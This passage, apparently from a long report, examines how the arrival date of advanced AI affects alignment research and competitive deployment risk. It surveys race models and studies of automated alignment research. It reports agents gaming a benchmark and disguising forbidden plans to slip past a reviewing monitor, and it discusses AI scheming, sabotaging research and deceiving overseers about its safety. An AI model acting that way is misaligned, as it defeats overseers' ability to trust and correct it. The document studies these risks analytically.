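The answers in Lifland's thread look more like a mixture of rates than a single rate. The readers' median risk was 74.5% for arrival between 2025 and 2030, and they put the risk at 34% for arrival after 2060. If alignment had a 74.5% chance of being unsolved after five or six years, a constant rate of solving it would reduce that chance to about 7% after fifty. The readers may have thought there was a fair chance that the problem is very hard. Some may also have expected a catastrophe even after researchers found a solution, since Lifland asked about catastrophe rather than unsolved alignment.

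*How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates the difficulty of alignment by comparing it with earlier engineering, using a scale from the AI researcher Chris Olah that includes the steam engine. It compares alignment only with the work of making steam engines safe, because people had useful engines for quite a while even though they often exploded. Asked whether researchers will finish in time, it answers "Very likely not". That answer depends on the paper's timelines as well as on the difficulty, so someone who accepted the comparison but expected AGI in 2060 might answer differently.

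### What a constant rate leaves out

Bates's model uses a single rate, which treats alignment as one discovery. If alignment instead takes three successive discoveries, each with a yearly rate of 0.15, the average total time is still twenty years, but the chance that alignment is unsolved is 96% after 5 years and 2% after 49. Compared with the single-step version, alignment is more likely to be solved in time if advanced AI arrives late, but less likely if it arrives early, because one lucky breakthrough can't complete all three steps.

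Partial progress can also reduce the risk. Bates tried a version of the model in which researchers can succeed by inventing a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before anyone gives it power, reasoning that governments might then ban unsafe AIs. This moved a lot of probability from catastrophe to alignment. Bates guessed that a plausible version with several steps could halve the risk again, but kept it out of the main results.

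In these models, alignment research that is unfinished when advanced AI arrives has no value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that human researchers can hand unfinished lines of research to AI-assisted or autonomous AI researchers, and that working on a neglected line now gives those successors more to choose from. If so, completing two of three steps would be valuable even if advanced AI arrived before the third was finished. This depends on AI systems being able to do the research, and on people being able to trust the results, before some other system becomes dangerous.

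The rate *r* is unlikely to stay constant. If research effort grows, the sum of each year's rate replaces *rT*. If the rate starts at 0.05 and grows by 10% a year instead of staying constant, the chance that alignment is unsolved falls from 78% to 72% for an arrival in 5 years, and from 9% to almost zero for one in 49 years. Growth lowers the chance more for later arrivals because the rate is highest in the final years.

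AI may speed up both capability and alignment research, in which case the chance that alignment is unsolved when APS systems arrive changes only if the two speed-ups differ. Suppose APS systems would have arrived in twenty years and the alignment rate is 0.05 per year, which gives a 37% chance that alignment is unsolved. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the systems arrive in two years and the chance is still 37%. If it makes capability research ten times faster but alignment research only five times faster, the chance rises to 61%. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will get a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research do.

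Some alignment research may be impossible until there are strong models to study. In an extreme case, researchers make no progress until three years before APS systems arrive, then solve alignment at a rate of 0.3 per year. The chance that alignment is still unsolved at arrival is 41%, whether the systems arrive in 2028 or 2068. If researchers have only one year, the chance is 74%. The risk in this case would depend on how long the world has models that are strong enough to learn from but not yet dangerous, rather than on the arrival date.

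Finally, the models assume that the arrival date doesn't depend on what safety researchers find. If researchers found evidence that alignment was hard, companies or governments might slow down. A delay from 5 years to 15 would cut the chance that a problem of middling difficulty is unsolved from 78% to 47%. In the mixture of easy and very hard problems, a ten-year delay that happens only when the problem is very hard would cut the chance from 53% to 50%. Safety research can also bring the date forward, because a technique that makes AI more reliable makes it more profitable, and companies can spend the extra money on building stronger systems.

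## How much alignment research fits before an early date

In the race models, an early date is harmful because it cuts alignment research short. *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) accepts that the date may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but argues that it should barely affect what researchers work on. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, based this argument on his estimate that a team needs about 18 months to implement, test and deploy whatever the best alignment idea is at the time. He suspected that the true figure was under six months, but left a margin because people underestimate how long projects take.

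Researchers should concentrate on implementing the best existing idea only if there is a real chance that AI will take off within about 18 months. Otherwise, whether takeoff is 10 or 100 years away, they should look for better ideas by improving their basic understanding and running the experiments they would learn most from. Recruitment has a longer horizon, because a brilliant student may need three to five years of study before making important progress. Wentworth thought the date mattered for recruitment decisions if it was less than about five years away.

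In 2022 he could say that most forecasters were very confident there would be no takeoff in the next 18 months. Some no longer are. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher roughly 18 months away or less. Such a system could set off a takeoff, so anyone who accepts the forecast has reason to be implementing already. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050 can still follow the original advice.

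When commenters questioned the 18-month figure, Wentworth explained that fairly complicated software projects generally take about that long, and that longer ones have usually run into unsolved research problems or bad management. Alignment could well involve unsolved research problems at the implementation stage. But his conclusion holds even if the figure is fairly far off. When a commenter asked what would change if the work took five years, he said he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100.

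The same commenter argued that some research, such as defining what an agent is, becomes useful only after many years, while better ways of confining an AI might gain a few weeks, so which is worth doing depends on the date. Wentworth called this a crux. He expects useful theoretical work to solve problems that many approaches share, so that each solution also helps some nearer-term project. His own work on abstraction began with theoretical questions about agents, but he thought it might also help interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. If he's right, unfinished research is rarely worthless, contrary to the assumption in Bates's model.

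Daniel Paleka objected that researchers can use timelines to judge whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. Interpretability methods that work on transformers, the design behind current language models, might fail completely on other designs. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought people should study directly which design will come first, because the date depends on the design, not the reverse. Adam Jermyn replied with a case where the date does affect the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AI would arrive later, and researchers would have time to invent more efficient designs that nobody can build today. A long deliberate pause might have the same effect, which would make some of today's alignment research less useful.

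Another commenter compared AI with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The basic principles of aerodynamics were already decades old, so it was too late for new theory to influence the first flyers. On this view, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already exists, and someone who needs five years of training should probably not start. This commenter's horizon is longer than Wentworth's, but both think the date matters more to someone choosing a career than to an established researcher choosing a project.

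### Research that more people can't speed up

Wentworth's advice is compatible with the arrival date having a large effect on the alignment-difficulty premise. Researchers could do the same work in the same order whatever the date, and still finish much less of it if AI came early. In 2022, Nate Soares distinguished between research that more people can speed up by dividing it among themselves and research that has to happen in sequence, because each step needs the understanding gained in the one before. Hiring doesn't shorten the second kind, so how much less they would finish depends on how much of the work is sequential.

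Soares gave a simplified example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The remaining 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. The table applies this example to several arrival dates.

| Time until AGI | People needed to finish the 900 person-years | Progress on each 25-year piece |
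|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 36 | Finished, with a year to spare |
| 24 years | 45 | 96% |
| 10 years | 90 | 40% |
| 5 years | 180 | 20% |

Funders can respond to an early date by paying more researchers to work on the 900 person-years, but extra researchers don't help with the 25-year pieces. Soares was answering researchers who say that their work advances alignment more than it advances AI capabilities, and he wanted to show that this can still be a bad trade. If AGI is 26 years away, work that completes all 900 person-years but brings AGI two years closer is fatal, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces. In the exp(−*rT*) model, hiring raises *r*, but a 25-year piece keeps *r* at zero for 25 years.

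Nobody knows how long the sequential part of alignment research will take, or whether there is one. An earlier AGI date lowers the chance of finishing in time by the probability that the work would fit before the later date but not before the earlier one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sequential part is equally likely to take 3, 15 or 60 years. Bringing AGI forward from 20 years away to 10 cuts the chance of finishing from two thirds to one third, while bringing it forward from 50 years to 20 leaves the chance at two thirds.

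Soares classed theoretical work on minds and optimisation as sequential because it depends on finding the right concepts. He thought fields such as mathematics and quantum physics often advance when a new generation grows up with a flawed framework and is young enough to replace it. By that standard he considered 25 years optimistic. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide among researchers, and much alignment research falls somewhere in between. He also suspected that skilled new researchers add less than you would expect from their number, because each tends to start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one.

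A critic noted that Soares's examples came from theory and mathematics, which are unusually sequential, and that engineering has advanced much faster in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another critic argued that Soares's conclusion follows if success requires a complete theory, but that practical techniques might be good enough to align systems of about human ability, which could then help align stronger ones. Someone who expects this can accept the distinction between the two sorts of research and still think that an early date does fairly little harm.

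### Whether AI can make up for lost years

Soares anticipated the reply that AI would provide a huge number of researcher-years just before the dangerous period, even if few calendar years remained. He answered that this assumes little of the work has to be done in sequence. But AI researchers may also think faster than people, which would shorten sequential work. Suppose a research project would take people 25 years, with 20 spent thinking and 5 waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times faster would finish in 7 years, while one that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over 5.

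An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, suggests that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up work and combining the results. It gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents cooperate on a project. Better coordination of this kind could let many AI researchers share work that people now do one step at a time.

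The deadline for sequential research might also be later than the arrival date. David Manheim commented on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning the AGI wouldn't necessarily remove the later risk. If so, research finished too late for the first APS systems could still be in time for the more dangerous ones.

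### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the question of whether language models, which already contribute to building their successors, could help alignment researchers as much. By August the company had a larger test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set up teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one kind of bad behaviour to reduce in a small open model. There were ten:

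| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it privately "knows" to be false when under pressure |
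| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

After four other agents surveyed the published research, five researcher agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU. Monitoring agents checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from the researcher agent or a stronger model.

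For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

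The agents improved on all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all simulated conversations run with Petri, an automated auditing tool, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

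For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Anthropic's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Another 30 agent runs started from the human ideas and did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

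The comparison favours the agents in several ways, most of which Chen and colleagues point out. The humans could not see results and improve their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little or nothing to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the humans. The human researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

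Anthropic says that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the 20% is the average of the human proposals. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic treats the result as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest test so far of having each AI generation align the next. But it covered only the ten known failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same sort of audit that produced the final score.

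This leaves open how well the agents would do on problems without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have measured, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but Chen and colleagues worry that future failures may appear only when an AI works for days. Each test would then take far longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Calendar time would also limit alignment research more, because even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

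### The same model on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on problems with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how far people can control a language model's "persona", which is close to alignment research, and the other was about detecting changes in data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to produce a paper, which the original authors then graded.

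They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to faulty machines and hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and built their papers around the negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

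AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than changing the research. This suggests that AI may judge research better than it produces it, although Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model or tools probably doesn't explain them. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them, so their result could go out of date quickly.

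Together with Anthropic's study, it suggests that current AI speeds up measurable research much more than research that requires choosing what to measure. The effect on the alignment-difficulty premise depends on how much of each field is measurable. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If half of alignment research is measurable, the field as a whole moves about 1.8 times faster. If 90% of capability research is measurable, that field moves about 5.3 times faster. At these speeds, the chance that alignment is still unsolved in the earlier twenty-year example would rise from 37% to 71%.

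The 50% and 90% figures are invented. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If it depends heavily on such research, the same weakness would slow capability research and push back the arrival date.

### Why people might not be able to trust the work

One of Carlsmith's 2025 essays on solving the alignment problem asks whether people can safely automate alignment research. He argues for trying because he thinks that if AI massively accelerates capability research while safety research still relies on slow and scarce humans, those humans probably won't have enough time, unless companies hold back a great deal. This reason becomes stronger as timelines get shorter.

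He proposes first building an AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, then using it to work out how to align a superintelligence. Building this researcher can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, since anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build the researcher. It may be much easier, and it could succeed even if people could never align a superintelligence by themselves.

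Carlsmith expects the main difficulty to be judging the AI's work. Some research aims to improve a measured score, as in Anthropic's study. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where people who disagree about what an experiment means can run another one, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. People can check conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall safety plan makes sense, only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record of doing this in philosophy and politics is poor. He hopes automated empirical research will give people better ways to check conceptual research.

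Companies will want reliable AI scientists in many fields, so commercial pressure should help solve the problem of checking their work. But Carlsmith notes that the solution could come too late if AI automates capability research well before biology or physics. An AI might also scheme, secretly pursuing its own aims by sabotaging its research or deliberately doing it badly. And even a trustworthy AI researcher might not have enough time or computing power to finish. Carlsmith therefore thinks holding back capabilities would still be extremely important. The training pauses of 2026 gained a little time this way.

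AIs that do alignment research could also produce false confidence even if they are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider unnoticed mistakes rather than scheming. Training rewards an AI for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people are worst at spotting. Some may be unlike human errors. Their example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

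Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how evidence is combined, because agents that share training data and internal parameters may share blind spots. Suppose five tests would each miss a misaligned system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If all five miss the same systems, it is 20%. A safety report that assumes independence could greatly understate the risk even if it describes each test accurately. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistake might be discovered only after a dangerous system is released.

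A large body of mistaken research by AI systems could make a misaligned system look safe enough to deploy. If an early arrival date leads companies to rely on automated research before people can check it, the premise that alignment is difficult could become more likely even if the amount of research increases.

A check that catches cheating now may also stop working. Anthropic's automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer. A second AI caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of the cheating, but warns that future models may not reveal their intentions so openly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored.

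Losses like this reduce the benefit of a later date. Suppose researchers produce one unit of useful methods every year, and existing methods lose a third of their value each year as models change. After 5 years they have 2.6 units, and after 49 years they have only 3.0. Decades of extra time add almost nothing to the stock of such methods, while theory that still applies to new systems keeps accumulating. The loss probably comes with each new generation of models rather than each calendar year, so rapid progress would make methods obsolete faster and leave less time to replace them.

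## A race model of competitive pressure to deploy

Unfinished alignment research leads to disaster only if somebody uses an unsafe system. Many people expect this to be more likely if advanced AI arrives early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a compressed timeline intensifies competition and leaves less time for safety work that may take years to produce results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this kind of competition.

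In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A weaker team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

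Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

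### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning like this is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore stays behind as long as:

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

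The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower behind, which is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The paper gives the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader with a gap of 0.5 or more takes full precautions.

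When the gap is 0.1, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.2 from the race and the follower 0.1. Both would get five times as much, 1 and 0.5, if they agreed that the follower would accept defeat and the leader would take full precautions. But the follower could then break the agreement, overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.9, and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues leave the units abstract, but one way to picture the gap is as a team's lead time divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If that delay is ten months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.3.

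### More teams and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters much more than willingness to take risks. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas, for three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
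|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, since at least one of the five is probably capable enough to win without skimping on safety.

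Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. But further information has a less regular effect than the paper's abstract suggests. At enmity 0.5 in the table, the race is safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

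Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal progress until it deploys, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so information can't help them keep a bargain. Real companies release one model after another and watch what their rivals do, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption.

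### Where a date could enter

Armstrong's model doesn't include an arrival date, so teams with the same capabilities, enmity and information will choose the same safety levels whether the race ends in 2028 or 2068. An early date raises the pressure to deploy only if it narrows the capability gaps between teams, adds rivals, raises enmity or leaves less time for agreements.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people respond to gaps between competitors much as the model assumes. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. The experiment was a simplified game, so companies deciding whether to deploy a product may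 behave differently.

It is much less clear that an early date narrows the gaps between companies. If the leading companies are close together now, an early date leaves them little time to pull away from each other, but it also gives the companies further back less time to catch up. And if early arrival comes with a fast takeoff, as Kokotajlo expects, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability.

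An early arrival date could also raise the pressure to deploy by making alignment harder, so that precautions take longer. Suppose alignment methods are so immature that full precautions take 30 months instead of 10. A three-month lead then gives a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and with enmity of 0.5 the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The effect would be smaller if AI sped up safety work as much as it sped up everything else.

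Carlsmith expected that once some developers can build APS systems, more and more will be able to unless people act to prevent it. This growth would begin whenever the systems arrive, so it's no reason to expect more rivals after an early arrival than after a late one. There may even be fewer, a possibility Forethought considers in its comparison of early and late arrival.

The number of rivals itself could matter a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during takeoff. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's risk by at least:

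*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer money sooner. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. In Gan's main example the sum is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If all the companies had to move at the same speed, they would accept the month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25%. (These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, which isn't quite the same as the probability of catastrophe.)

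Gan chose the inputs so that three racing companies would finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project. With two companies the chance falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. These results assume that extra companies don't add to the industry's risk at a given speed. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of risk, newcomers can make the others slow down, but the total risk still rises with each added company in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

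*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a market above a critical size race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Knowing that extra resources made AGI arrive sooner is therefore not enough to tell whether they made it more dangerous.

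**Enmity.** *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if governments see coming second as infinitely bad, it becomes rational for them to dismantle safeguards to go faster. Armstrong's paper stops at an enmity of 1, but its reasoning extends easily to higher values. However much the follower dreads losing, it can't cut its safety below zero, so it can't overtake a leader whose safety is lower than the gap. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 when enmity is 0.5 and about 0.3 when enmity is 1, but greater enmity doesn't reduce it further. Extreme enmity therefore removes every safeguard only when the teams are level or a leader wrongly thinks they are.

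The size of the prize has a similar effect in Gan's model. If arriving first mattered half as much to winning, the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. If it mattered twice as much, the chance would be 81%.

Governments may treat the race as more urgent, and be less willing to share technology or trust inspectors, if they expect it to end in 2028 rather than 2060. But the winner in 2060 would gain just as much power over the others. Rival countries might also build trust or accumulate grievances before then, and nobody can predict which from the date alone.

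The argument that an early date leaves too little time for agreements is stronger, since treaties and inspection regimes often take years to set up. Carlsmith was pessimistic about cooperation partly because of how countries had handled climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet more than thirty years later countries still hadn't solved the problem. His example suggests that even a few extra decades may not be enough.

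Firms might also restrain themselves without a formal agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable outcome at low risk. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and at high risk pacing is stable but racing is not. A pacing leader races until it is a certain distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. So if early arrival makes disaster more likely and the firms know it, they have more reason to hold back. But pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly, so early arrival makes racing more likely if it means that safety research is slow compared with capability research.

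In this model, firms agree about how dangerous the technology is, but real companies don't. A company that thinks the risk is low will behave as the model predicts for a low-risk world, even if the risk is high.

A company achieves little by slowing down alone. In Gan's main example, a company that cuts its capability research to almost nothing leads its two rivals to reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three had to make the same cut. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race continues. If it led every company to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would race harder in response, and the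 chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With a limit on speed as well, it would fall to 4%.

### Why real companies might not race

In Armstrong's model, the winner always deploys what it has built. Carlsmith points out that people usually respond to an unsafe technology by not using it much. If engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect few people to fly. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

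Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, but this doesn't seem to have caused a race to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have set a high enough minimum standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can keep competition from reducing safety. Carlsmith calls the amount of harm competition does in a given industry "an empirical question", and he warns against confusing game theory with "the concrete mess of social and political reality".

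He still thought AI could turn out worse than medicine. A company that releases a risky system gets the profit, while everybody shares the danger. Each release may add so little risk that no single decision looks reckless, but the risks add up.

Armstrong's teams differ only in capability, whereas Carlsmith's developers also differ in how careful they are, and one careless developer may be enough to do serious harm. If each has an independent 5% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. The number of developers matters less if alignment turns out to be easy, since even careless developers may then do little harm. Developers who spend less on safety may get ahead and end up with the most powerful systems, but responsible developers may find it easier to attract talent and money.

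Some of the pressure to deploy comes from how useful advanced AI would be, not from rivals. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines, cure cancer or plan military campaigns. Even if the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance, people would find it very hard not to use them in a pandemic. A company with no competitors would feel the same temptation whether advanced AI arrived in 2030 or 2060.

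An AI that pretends to be aligned also undermines the race model's assumption that each team knows how safe its own system is. Suppose both teams believe that the leader's safety is 0.6, but the system has deceived them and the true figure is 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70% instead of the 40% they expect, although neither team has knowingly taken extra risk. An early arrival date makes this worse if, as Kokotajlo argued, overseers with less time detect less deception.

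### Putting numbers on the lead

Some planners describe future scenarios by how far ahead the leading company is, rather than by the year. In Plan C, a scenario from *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. Its leaders are willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they lean towards proceeding, and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning.

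If we again measure the lead in time, we can see how much it could matter within that range. The table gives the leader's safety in Armstrong's model when enmity is 0.5.

| Lead | Full precautions take 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A forecaster who knows only that AGI will arrive in 2029 can't tell which row or column applies. The table assumes that the leader uses as much of its lead for safety as it can without being overtaken. Plan C's leaders might use less, since they care so much about winning.

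Published estimates of how much safety measures would help also tend to leave out the arrival year. Gan cites Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risk of AI takeover and estimated in 2025 that there is a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies make almost no safety effort during takeoff. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the risk falls from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In Gan's model, a common delay of at most 12 months reduces the risk from 75% to 47%.

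The delay Gan models has about the same effect if takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, reducing the risk to 43%. But Gan adjusted the model so that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether a slower takeoff would be safer in itself.

To estimate risk from an arrival date, a forecaster would have to estimate the leader's likely lead at that date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full precautions take 12 months and enmity is 0.5. If AI arrives early and the leader is equally likely to be one or three months ahead, average safety is 33% and the chance of disaster is 67%. If AI arrives late and the leader is equally likely to be three or six months ahead, average safety is 75% and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the leads were swapped, the late arrival would be more dangerous.

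## Forethought's comparison of early and late arrival

Anyone who applies the race model to a particular year has to guess who will be leading then and by how much. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note, describes three possible arrival dates in enough detail to make such guesses. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for very advanced AI. The note is for people deciding when to spend their time and money on AI risk, and it compares how much their work would achieve in each scenario. Forethought calls this the scenario's "leverage" and keeps it separate from how likely the scenario is.

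### Three arrival dates

In the short, medium and long timelines scenarios, AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively. This milestone is close to the AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher", and APS systems could exist some time before it.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
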